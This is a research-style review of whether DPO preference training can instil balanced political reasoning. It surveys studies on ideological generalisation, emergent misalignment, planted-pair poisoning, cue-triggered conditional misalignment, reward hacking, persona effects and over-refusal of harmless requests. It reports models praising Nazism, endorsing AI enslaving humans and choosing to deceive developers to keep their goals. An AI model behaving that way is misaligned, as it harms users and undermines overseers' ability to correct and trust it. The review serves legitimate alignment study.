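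Another test came closer to measuring hatred of an out-group. The model chose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from different groups, and the researchers worked out how many members of each group it treated as equal to one member of a reference group, so a ratio of 1 means equal value. For 14 political orientations, including fascist, communist and religious fundamentalist, the typical ratio differed from 1 by a factor of about 28 before training and about 5 afterwards. The training included no instruction to value lives equally, so this is some evidence that the change went beyond style. But the test uses forced choices, and in *AuAu* these were a poor guide to realistic behaviour.

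### Why each reward fails alone

According to Phan and colleagues, training for either goal alone pushes the model into a shortcut. If only symmetry is rewarded, the easiest solution is to write the same cautious text about everyone. Two refusals or two vague surveys are perfectly symmetrical, and they are much easier to write than two substantial answers with the same depth and scrutiny.

Claude's results show the trade-off. Claude 3 Opus had a higher sentiment score than any of the later Claude models in the study, but by far the lowest helpfulness score. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, its answers became more alike, partly because they became less useful. Sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, while helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

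Rewarding helpfulness alone fails to ensure balance because the judge sees one answer at a time. If a user asks how bad gun control is, the model can earn full marks with a slanted attack, then earn them again by defending gun rights with a different standard of evidence. Judged separately, each answer does what the user wanted.

Even the combined reward would not rule out fanaticism. A model that wrote equally hateful attacks on landowners and peasants would be consistent, like the person who hates all animals. The midpoint between two anchors is also the wrong target when both anchors are fanatical, because a compromise between a fascist and a communist fanatic could still call for mass killing. The proposal should give the highest reward to answers with as little of each fanatical trait as possible, whatever their political position. Symmetry would be an additional check that the judge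 treats fanatics on every side alike.

### From rewards to preference pairs

Political Consistency Training uses reinforcement learning, so its results don't show that DPO would work as well. But the reward table can help a developer decide which pairs to use.

DPO uses only which answer in a pair is better, not by how much. Under the combined reward, a balanced and helpful answer (12) beats a strongly slanted one (3) by nine points, while balanced fence-sitting (4) beats the same slanted answer by only one. Once a developer turns these scores into pairs, both comparisons start with the same weight. A dataset with many pairs of the second kind would train the model to fence-sit, although the original reward only slightly favors fence-sitting over a slanted answer.

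Fence-sitting should therefore rarely be the chosen answer, and the dataset needs evasive rejected answers as well as fanatical ones. If all the rejected answers were fanatical, the model could still easily avoid fanaticism by evading the question. Training only against evasive answers would reward the model for taking a position without teaching it to do so fairly.

Training for symmetry takes a further step, because symmetry depends on the answers to two prompts and DPO's loss compares answers to one prompt at a time. A developer could sample several answers to each of two matched requests, such as one for the landowners' best argument and one for the peasants'. A judge would then compare every pair of answers across the two requests and pick the pair that matches best in depth and scrutiny. Those two would become the chosen answers, and a badly matched pair could supply the rejected ones.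 If one answer in the badly matched pair was good by itself, the developer should reject only the other.

The developer would also have to check the model that writes the examples. Phan and colleagues had four models write pairs of left and right anchors. In 55% of GPT-5.5's pairs, the two anchors were too similar to be useful, while the other three models produced usable pairs at least 97% of the time. GPT-5.5 also sometimes resisted the right-wing role but never the left-wing one. If a model resisted only some kinds of fanaticism, the proposed dataset would be short of good examples of those kinds.

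Finally, GRPO keeps collecting new answers as the model changes. DPO would gain some of that advantage in an adversarial loop like the one described earlier.

### What developers do

Developers have commercial and political reasons to measure balance. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. Stray and colleagues report that companies have since tuned their models using various neutrality tests.

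Anthropic's test uses paired requests from opposing sides. A model does well if it helps with both, or declines both when neither is acceptable. The test separately records refusals and how often a model volunteers opposing views. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic also described using reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. That is a sensible default for chatbots, but it differs from the proposal's aim, because a balanced reasoner may reach a conclusion associated with one side.

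OpenAI's test scores single answers for five kinds of bias, but Phan and colleagues point out that it does not compare how helpful a model is to opposing sides. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, sets out neutrality goals under the heading "Seek the truth together". The heading suggests that OpenAI wants accuracy as well as neutrality. A developer who adopted both goals would still need a rule for cases like the fallen harvests.

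Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for covering only the US liberal-conservative divide, not using human raters, and loosely defining words such as "balance" and "bias". They also call the tests proprietary, but Anthropic has published its paired requests, so Phan and colleagues were able to use them.

The companies' methods leave open whether DPO can instil a whole character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Open Character Training*. They wrote a short constitution for each of 11 characters, including humorous, caring and malevolent ones, and trained three small open models. A stronger model wrote the chosen answers by following the constitution, and the model in training wrote the rejected ones without it. After DPO on these pairs, the researchers added SFT on text in which the model reflected on its own character.

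The trained models' choices between traits shifted towards the intended character. They also stayed in character under adversarial prompts better than models controlled by instructions alone or by activation steering. Their general abilities hardly changed. This is the closest precedent for using DPO to instil a way of thinking, though the added SFT makes it hard to tell how much DPO contributed.

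To adapt the method, a developer could write one constitution that describes balanced reasoning and another that describes the three fanatical traits. The same model could then write one answer under each constitution, so that differences between models would not reveal which answer was labeled balanced.

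## Side effects beyond the trained topics

The proposal works only if a model trained on pairs about land reform, religion and a few dozen other subjects also reasons in a balanced way about everything else. Training can also have unintended effects on other subjects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained a model on 200 answers about economics, and its views on criminal justice, the environment and culture also changed. They call this ideological generalisation. One of their training sets consisted of balanced answers, so the study is directly relevant to the proposal.

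### From economics to other subjects

Graham and colleagues wrote 200 technical questions, such as what determines the best tax base. Claude Opus 4 answered each one in three ways: as an economist who stresses efficient markets, as one who stresses market failures and inequality, and as a balanced textbook would. Its instructions required dry academic prose and banned any mention of parties or politicians. The researchers read every answer, and OpenAI's moderation check passed all the datasets. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each dataset.

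To measure the effects, they asked the original and fine-tuned models about many other subjects. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (strongly right-wing) to 1 (strongly left-wing). The shift on a prompt *p* is the difference between the two models' average scores:

Δ(*p*) = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original model

Breadth is the range of subjects on which the average shift clearly differs from zero. Negative numbers in the table are shifts to the right.

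| Subject | Right-leaning training | Left-leaning training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average of ten such subjects | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Hobbies and practical skills | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

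Training also changed how the models answered questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The original model chose options like "right" or "clockwise" 47% of the time, the right-leaning model 54% and the left-leaning model 42%. None of the models changed its choices between east and west, so the effect was probably just an association between words.

Amplification is the fine-tuned model's shift minus the prompted model's shift. For the prompted model, the researchers showed the original GPT-4.1 five of the training answers and told it to keep the same style and values on all topics. On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the effect of training (−0.21 against −0.26 for the right-leaning answers). On criminal justice, the same kind of prompt moved the model 0.11 to the left, while training moved it 0.31 to the right, an amplification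 of −0.42.

The left-leaning model showed much less amplification. Its extra shift was at most 0.10 on each of the ten subjects and about zero on criminal justice. A developer could still use prompting as a quick preview of training, by showing the model five balanced answers and asking about unrelated subjects. If its answers moved, training would probably move them too, but the right-leaning results show that unchanged answers would be weak evidence that training would not move them.

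Adding an equal amount of ordinary chatbot data reduced the spread but did not stop it. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed clearly from the original on all ten subjects, while the right-leaning model differed clearly on only two.

### What the balanced answers did

Training on balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. Graham and colleagues correctly conclude that balanced economics still has right-wing implications compared with the original model, but the change looks more like moderation than a conversion to right-wing views. The original model averaged 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral, which put it slightly left of neutral, and the shift of −0.05 brought it closer to the middle. On 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys, the balanced model's answers also became more like those of both Democrats and Republicans.

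On the Political Compass's economic axis, balanced training moved the model further right than right-leaning training did. Lower scores are further left, and the original model scored −8.38, the right-leaning model −4.00 and the balanced model −3.50. When the researchers repeated the main test on Gemma 3, a smaller open model, balanced training again moved it further right (−0.060) than right-leaning training did (−0.039). Reading the training answers would not have revealed the size of these shifts, so a developer has to test the trained model.

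The results on extreme views are more worrying. One set of 85 prompts invited right-wing extremism, such as race science and antisemitism, and another invited left-wing extremism, such as denying communist atrocities or endorsing revolutionary violence. Each model received an extremity rating from 0 to 1, based on a judge's scores. In a separate test, users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as cutting down on insulin, and the judge rated how firmly the model pushed back.

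| Training | Extremity, right-wing prompts | Extremity, left-wing prompts | Pushback on delusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Balanced, academic prose | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Balanced, chatbot style | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Balanced, business questions | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Right-leaning, academic prose | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Left-leaning, academic prose | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
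| Accurate advice on food safety | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.82 |

On the right-wing prompts, the balanced academic model scored as badly as the right-leaning one. In a later run with more answers per prompt, the balanced model scored 0.29 and the right-leaning model 0.40, both worse than the original model's 0.14.

Graham and colleagues do not explain why balanced training raised these scores, but the scoring rules may be one reason. The judge rated how well an answer resisted the extreme premise, and extremity is one minus that rating. An unexplained refusal scores 0.4 to 0.6 for extremity, and an answer that gives "both sides" to bigotry scores 0.6 to 0.8. A model could therefore get a higher extremity score without endorsing anything. If 31% of the balanced model's answers to the right-wing prompts had changed from a firm rebuttal to a dry survey of both sides scoring 0.7, that alone would account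 for the rise from 0.09 to 0.28.

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning weakened the model's safety training. The paper cites earlier studies in which almost any fine-tuning made models less safe, although it treats ideological generalisation as a different effect. The balanced model pushed back against delusions as firmly as the original, so it had not lost its general resistance to bad premises. The model trained on food safety also became only slightly more extreme. A habit of surveying both sides therefore seems the most likely explanation, but this is an inference, and some answers may really have endorsed extreme views.

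A developer could find out which kind of answer is the problem by reading the answers and counting endorsements, neutral surveys and unexplained refusals separately. If neutral surveys were the problem, some chosen answers in the preference pairs should flatly reject a dehumanising premise and say why. Training on balanced answers in a chatbot's usual style also did less damage than training on the academic ones, which is a reason to write chosen answers in the model's usual style.

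All these models learned through SFT, with no rejected answers. DPO on fanatical and balanced pairs would explicitly mark extreme text as worse, which might prevent the rise in extremity. It would also add fanatical text to the training data, which has its own risks.

### When harmful examples spread

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on unrelated topics. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws but did not mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, and it also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazi ideology and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, while the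 original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

The researchers found no similar effect when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. They therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind an answer as well as from its content. If so, the effect of fanatical text in a dataset depends on the prompt. A fanatical speech offered as political advice could teach the model to be fanatical, but the same speech is less likely to do so if a novelist requested it, because the assistant is then being helpful.

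Earlier safety training may not protect a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Many models seem to resist the effect, though. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so the researchers recommend stopping training earlier. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is enough, because they saw no clear point at which a model had learned the task but not the misalignment. A developer can test versions of the model saved throughout training to see whether early stopping would work.

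Researchers also disagree about why the behaviour spreads. One explanation is that the model infers what kind of character would write the training answers, then plays that character everywhere. Graham and colleagues found signs of this. Their right-leaning economist model took race science seriously when a question presented it academically, but resisted conspiracy theories. A model trained on pseudoscientific food advice accepted claims that challenged the mainstream, whether from the left or the right.

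Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the comparison with a change of character. They used the original model's internal representations to measure how far each test prompt was from the training data. After training, the model tended to give more evil answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. On this account, training on land reform would affect answers about inheritance tax more than answers about gardening.

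Both explanations suggest testing the model on subjects at various distances from the training data. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that as fine-tuning made a persona more common on the trained subject, the persona also became more common on other subjects, and the two rates often followed a straight line after a standard mathematical transformation. A developer could estimate that line from early versions of the model and use it to predict how far an unwanted trait would spread with more training.

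### Harmless facts and a whole character

Harmless text can also give a model a persona. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, put up to 32 questions and answers about a historical person's life into a prompt without naming the person. The more facts they included, the more readily the model took on that identity. They used prompting rather than fine-tuning, but Graham and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on outdated bird taxonomy also shifted a model's apparent identity.

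The balanced answers in a dataset could create a persona in the same way. If they all sound like the same secular, university-educated American, the model might adopt that person's opinions along with the careful reasoning. Using balanced answers from people of different religions, countries and political traditions would make this less likely.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested how deeply a persona changes a model. The personas were historical figures who believed things now known to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". They applied a simple classifier to the model's internal activations to place each false claim on a scale from 0, where false statements normally lie, to 1, where true ones do. They also had the model make such a claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B.

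| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2 |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 |

The last row uses different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it is only roughly comparable. The model trained with Open Character Training, Maiya and colleagues' method combining DPO with SFT, defended the persona's false beliefs far more often than the SFT model did. This is encouraging for a developer who wants training for balance to affect more than style, but a persona instilled by accident could also affect more than style.

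The same challenge would be a good test for dogmatic certainty. After training on balanced answers, a model should reconsider a weak claim when someone objects but maintain a well-supported one.

### Fanatical text as the rejected answer

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, training made harmful answers more likely, whereas the proposal uses fanatical text as the rejected example in each pair. No one seems to have tested the proposal's side effects directly yet by training a model on such pairs and then asking it about unrelated subjects.

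*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* compares SFT with DPO on two models, using 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the harmful answer was labeled as the chosen one. After SFT on the harmful answers, between 1.2% and 8% of the models' answers to Betley and colleagues' open-ended questions were misaligned. After DPO on the full pairs, none of 800 answers were misaligned.

DPO also changed the probabilities that the models assign to answers. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigned a higher probability to the harmful answer in 24.8% of new pairs, after adjusting for length. SFT raised this to 54–56%, and DPO to 67–71%. For Qwen3-8B, DPO had a weaker effect than SFT. So even when a model's written answers look safe, a developer should check which of two prepared answers the model assigns a higher probability, using subjects outside the training data.

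This experiment shows what might happen under the proposal if many labels were wrong. It also suggests that such mistakes would matter more in RLHF. After the researchers trained reward models on the same pairs, the share of new pairs in which the models scored the harmful answer higher rose from 0% to at least 87%. Such a reward model would then reward a language model for harmful answers during training.

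The closest evidence about harmful text on the rejected side is reassuring but limited. According to Epifano (2026) in *Correct, Don't Delete*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) swapped the labels on preference pairs linked to a harmful behaviour. In the largest of three tests, this reduced the behaviour more than removing the pairs did, but in the two smaller tests it did not. Models also became less toxic when Kim and Lee trained them with toxic rejected answers, but Kim and Lee did not check for effects on unrelated subjects. Likelihood displacement remains the main known danger.

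Epifano's own experiment supports including the other half of the pair, a good answer to the same prompt. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary conversations, and 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. He then either deleted some of the bad answers before training or replaced them with correct ones.

| Share of bad answers changed | Misaligned after deletion (%) | Misaligned after correction (%) |
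|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 14.1 |

The comparison is slightly biased towards correction because Epifano kept the number of training steps the same, so after deletion the model saw the remaining bad answers more often. But when he deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, still above the 19.5% from correcting the original questions. This suggests that balanced answers may work best on the prompts that draw out fanaticism. The experiment used SFT, so we don't yet know whether DPO gives the same advantage.

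Developers should take more care if they first train a model to write fanatical answers, as Kim and Lee did for toxic ones. That step uses SFT on harmful text, the setting where emergent misalignment is best established. A separate model could write the rejected answers instead, so the chatbot never has to learn to.

### Adding good examples during pre-training

Training on good examples can also affect behavior on subjects the examples do not cover. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI. For two others, they added millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

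They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. The researchers had written added documents about situations like those in one group of questions, but none for the second group. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, as a percentage.

| Pre-training text | Questions with related documents | Other questions |
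|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

The benefit largely survived later training. After the same SFT and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pre-trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action on 9% of the first group of questions, compared with 34% for the model pre-trained on ordinary text. The model pre-trained on extra text about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, so bad examples in pre-training need not make the finished model worse.

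These results support Althaus and colleagues' suggestions to add good examples to pre-training and not to rely on filters. Many of the documents described an AI that considered and rejected a harmful option, much as an AI giving a balanced answer might consider and reject a fanatical argument. Developers might not have to retrain a model from scratch, since adding the documents only in the last 1% of the original training gave almost as much benefit after SFT and DPO.

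But the models were small, the test consisted of simple choices between two actions, and none of the documents was about political fanaticism. The models trained on good examples also scored two to four percentage points lower on general abilities. Tice and colleagues found that the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, so a developer would still have to test for it after any later fine-tuning.

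### Refusing to explain extremist ideas

A model trained to reject fanatical text might start to avoid the subject of fanaticism altogether. It could refuse to tell a student why *Mein Kampf* persuaded people, or to help a moderator recognise a coded slogan.

DPO can change refusals unpredictably. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) applied it to several models after SFT, and refusals of harmless requests rose in some and fell in others. In one Llama model, they rose from 22.0% to 31.3%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 92.8% to 96.2%. When the harmless pairs were built another way, two Llama runs refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless requests, and the second refused fewer harmful requests than the first. A single successful run is therefore poor evidence that a method avoids this problem.

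These tests covered safety in general, so a developer would need a separate test for extremism. It could pair each legitimate request with a harmful one on the same subject. For example, a historian might ask how a Nazi pamphlet appealed to unemployed workers, while an activist asks for a new pamphlet that does the same. The model should help the historian and refuse the activist, and the developer should compare refusal rates for each kind of request before and after training.

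Counting refusals would miss answers that comply but are too vague to use. A historian could check whether an explanation of a pamphlet names the pamphlet's actual claims and techniques.

### Less variety in answers

Preference training can make a model give the same answer about land reform repeatedly, even though many good answers are possible. The solution behind DPO, described earlier, multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is its reward. Suppose a model is equally likely to support the reform, oppose it or say that the evidence is unclear, each time with balanced reasoning. If the raters give supportive answers a reward just 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, supportive answers become e² (about 7.4) times as likely as each of the others. Their probability rises from 33% to 79%, while each of the others falls to 11%.

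This result is calculated from an idealised formula, but two studies suggest a similar risk in practice. Mouiche and Bahi measured a squeezing effect under DPO, and Tam found a narrower range of political positions after post-training. Neither study counted how many different arguments the models could still produce.

Some loss of variety is intended, since fanatical answers should become rare. A developer should therefore measure variety only among balanced answers. One way is to ask the same question 100 times, group the answers by their conclusion and main argument, and calculate the effective number of answers from the share *p*ᵢ of each group:

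effective number = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

Three equally common answers give an effective number of 3. Shares of 79%, 11% and 11% give about 1.9, even though all three answers appear. The developer should compare this number with the original model's at the same sampling settings, because those settings also affect variety. Readers should also look at answers to different questions, since a model could reach varied conclusions while giving every answer the same opening, the same two objections and the same cautious ending.

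## Whether the learned preference lasts

DPO is rarely the last step in a model's training. Developers may later teach the model about a company's products or use reinforcement learning to improve its coding, and users then send prompts unlike any in the training pairs. No known study has tested whether a preference for balanced reasoning lasts through these stages. Studies of toxic language and refusals suggest that later training could undo what a model learned from DPO.

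### What DPO changes inside a model

The learned preference may not last, partly because DPO leaves most of the model as it was. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, on pairs of toxic and harmless text. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the neurons that promoted insults and swear words had barely changed. Many tiny changes elsewhere had shifted the model's internal activity so that those neurons switched on less. A small edit to the trained model, without retraining, brought the score back to 0.458.

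Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, revised this account using four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. When they changed only the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO activity levels, they reproduced 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of the same type. A little over half of these neurons pushed away from toxicity, and the others pushed towards it. Copying the shifts of all the neurons that pushed away from toxicity reproduced at least 85% of the effect in every model.

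The two studies differ on where the change happens, but in both the model can still produce toxic text. If DPO works the same way on fanatical text, the model would still know about fanaticism, as Althaus and colleagues want, but it would also still be able to write like a fanatic.

*MetaSteer* (2026) offers a simple approximation of what DPO does. If **h**₀(*x*) is the list of numbers that represents a prompt just before the model picks its next token, DPO adds roughly the same list **d** to it for every prompt, scaled by a number α:

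**h**_DPO(*x*) ≈ **h**₀(*x*) + α**d**

The argument concerns a choice between two tokens, so it applies only loosely to whole answers, but it suggests how a strong prompt could overcome the training. Suppose DPO adds 3 to the log-probability of "mistaken" relative to "evil" as a description of one's opponents. If a prompt would put "evil" ahead by 5 without DPO, "evil" is still ahead by 2 with it.

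The internal effects also differ between models. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell chosen answers from rejected ones using a model's internal activity. After DPO on general chat data, the classifiers were less accurate for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, although the models' conversation quality hardly changed. A model that writes more balanced answers may therefore not represent the difference between balance and fanaticism any more clearly.

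The preference may also rest on the wrong features. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small adapter to satisfy a preference objective by turning a model's interpretable features up or down. The adapter relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting, compared with those for concepts such as honesty. The method differs from ordinary DPO, but if a preference for balance depended on tidy paragraphs, it could fail when a user asked for a speech.

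### Later fine-tuning

Harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used SFT to make two models refuse harmful requests, with either 256 or about 10,000 examples, and then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Some runs updated every parameter, while others used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added parameters. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got unsafe answers, which was zero for all four safety-trained models before the ordinary fine-tuning.

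| Model and number of safety examples | 100 instructions, all parameters | 100 instructions, LoRA | 5,000 instructions, all parameters | 5,000 instructions, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

These models had learned to refuse through SFT, so the results are only indirect evidence about a preference learned through DPO.

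Fine-tuning all parameters on 100 instructions also damaged the first Llama model's general performance, lowering its score on a broad knowledge test from 66.5% to 52.5%. But the corresponding Qwen model lost only three points on that test and still became unsafe, so general damage can't fully explain the loss of safety.

Guo and colleagues think the fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. As evidence, they found that 10 safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero after training on 100 instructions. Starting the answer with an apology reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with more safety training. Copying the original model's final-layer activity into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of its lean towards refusing, but this test is less informative because the final layer determines the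 next token almost directly.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises other explanations for why safety training may not last. The training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or depend on a small share of the parameters. A model may also drift back towards the behaviour it learned in pre-training, which involved far more data.

If the first tokens are the weak point, results about refusals may transfer poorly to balanced reasoning, because the first word can settle a refusal, whereas an argument about land reform has to stay balanced for hundreds of words. Drift towards pre-training could affect any habit, but the harm would depend on the prompt. A model with only pre-training might seldom call for killing landowners when asked a plain question, but might do so when continuing a revolutionary pamphlet.

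Even so, later fine-tuning is probably the most likely of these pressures to weaken a preference for balance. Companies do it routinely, and even harmless data can cause damage. One remedy is to include examples of the original behavior in the new training data. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that a few safety examples can limit the damage if they show clear refusals and cover varied kinds of harm. The equivalent here would be a small set of balanced answers that covers all three fanatical traits and many ideologies. Developers could also use LoRA for small updates, though it gave less protection in Guo and colleagues' larger runs.

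### Reinforcement learning after DPO

A high β, which holds the model close to the reference model, sounds like the cautious choice, but Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that it can lead to more reward hacking in later reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on general chat data at three values of β. They then used reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, with three small reward models scoring the answers, and compared those scores with the share of answers that were correct. At step *t*, the gap is:

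gap(*t*) = reward(*t*) / |reward(0)| − accuracy(*t*) / |accuracy(0)|

A positive gap means that the reward has grown more than real performance. Over a run, the positive gaps added up to 31.1 with β = 0.31, 43.0 with β = 1.0 and 145.8 with β = 2.38.

The evidence for the paradox is weak. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The penalty during reinforcement learning also grew with β, so the runs differed in both stages of training. The gap was negative most of the time, which by this definition means that accuracy had grown more than the reward. In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell to about minus three million, probably because the formula divides by the initial accuracy, which was close to zero.

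Sahoo and colleagues' explanation has problems too. They propose that a high β makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves it less room to improve honestly. But their measure of variety was almost the same for all three models (0.81 to 0.82), and the proof in their appendix shows that variety should rise with β. The study is a reason not to rely on a high β for protection, but it doesn't show that a low β is safer.

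It also measured mathematics rather than values. Einwiller and colleagues' tests of Olmo 3 are closer to the question, but that model had no special preference against authoritarianism to lose. A direct test would take a model trained on balanced and fanatical pairs, improve its coding with reinforcement learning, and regularly measure the probability it assigns to new fanatical answers.

### New prompts and long conversations

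A model can learn nearly every training pair and still behave much as before on other prompts. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a DPO experiment in which 10% of the pairs were planted. In those pairs, the chosen answer expressed a negative attitude to AI, and the rejected answer gave similar information without that attitude. After training, a Pythia model and a Qwen model both preferred the chosen answer in nearly all of the planted pairs. On new prompts, only 30% of the Pythia model's answers and 7% of the Qwen model's expressed the negative attitude.

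This is close to the proposal because DPO taught an attitude through answers with similar content. A preference learned from balanced and fanatical pairs could carry over better if those pairs made up most of the dataset. But a developer who measured the effect only on the training pairs would badly overestimate it.

Disguised requests are even harder to handle, and many worked even after the adversarial training described earlier. Someone seeking fanatical propaganda could disguise a request as fiction or translation, so both the training pairs and the tests should include requests like these.

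Long conversations also put pressure on the learned preference, because each answer depends on everything already in the conversation, while a typical preference pair contains one short prompt. Suppose a user praises a movement's founder for 30 turns and the model concedes a small point each time. By the end, the model's own concessions would be part of the case for fanaticism. Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts full of biographical facts suggest that such details can accumulate.

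No published experiment seems to have tested whether a preference for balanced reasoning learned through DPO lasts through a long conversation. A developer could ask the same question about land reform at the start of a conversation, then again after 10 and 30 turns in which the user pushes toward fanaticism. If the answers became less balanced, the next round of training could include pairs of responses to late turns in such conversations.

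### Faults that return in familiar contexts

After corrective training, a model can pass ordinary tests but still show the original problem in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used insecure code to cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, then trained the model on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. The harmful answers almost disappeared, but they returned at a low rate when a prompt asked the model to format its answer as Python code.

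Other experiments mixed good and bad examples, or used training prompts that gave an innocent reason for the bad behaviour. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to ordinary prompts and to prompts that resembled the harmful training data. The last row is for GPT-4.1 and the others for GPT-4o.

| Harmful training examples | Remedy | Cue in the test prompt | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
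| Insecure code | 10,000 good chats afterwards | Python format | Near 0 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code, 20% of the data | Good chats mixed in | Python format | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Poisonous fish recipes, 20% of the data | Safe recipes mixed in | A boring fishing trip | 0 | 8.7 |
| Insecure code | Users ask for it for teaching | Materials for a class | Near 0 | 7.1 |

A rate of 0.41% is low, but it could matter in a widely used product. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told Qureshi (2026) in an interview that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously misaligned behaviour could harm many people if a billion used the model.

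Betley and colleagues found that requests for teaching material avoided the problem, but the newer study in the last row revises that finding. It found very little misalignment in GPT-4o (0.3%), but GPT-4.1 did show misalignment when a question was worded like the teaching requests. So if a dataset marks a fanatical speech as the better answer when a novelist asks for one, the developer should check whether the trained model becomes more fanatical about real politics when a user merely sounds like a novelist.

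Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn different characters for different contexts. Training on good chats may then correct the character that appears in ordinary conversation but leave another that still appears in contexts involving code or the sea.

All these experiments used SFT, and the models had learned to write the harmful text. The proposal makes fanatical text the rejected answer, so the pairs themselves seem unlikely to create such a fault. The finding applies more directly when a developer uses the pairs to repair a model that is already fanatical in some contexts. For example, if the model had learned fanaticism from forum posts and all the pairs were plain questions, DPO might repair only its answers to plain questions.

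There is also some evidence from preference training. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning became more broadly misaligned. RLHF removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models carried out tasks as agents. A preference for balance learned in conversation might similarly fail when a model chooses actions.

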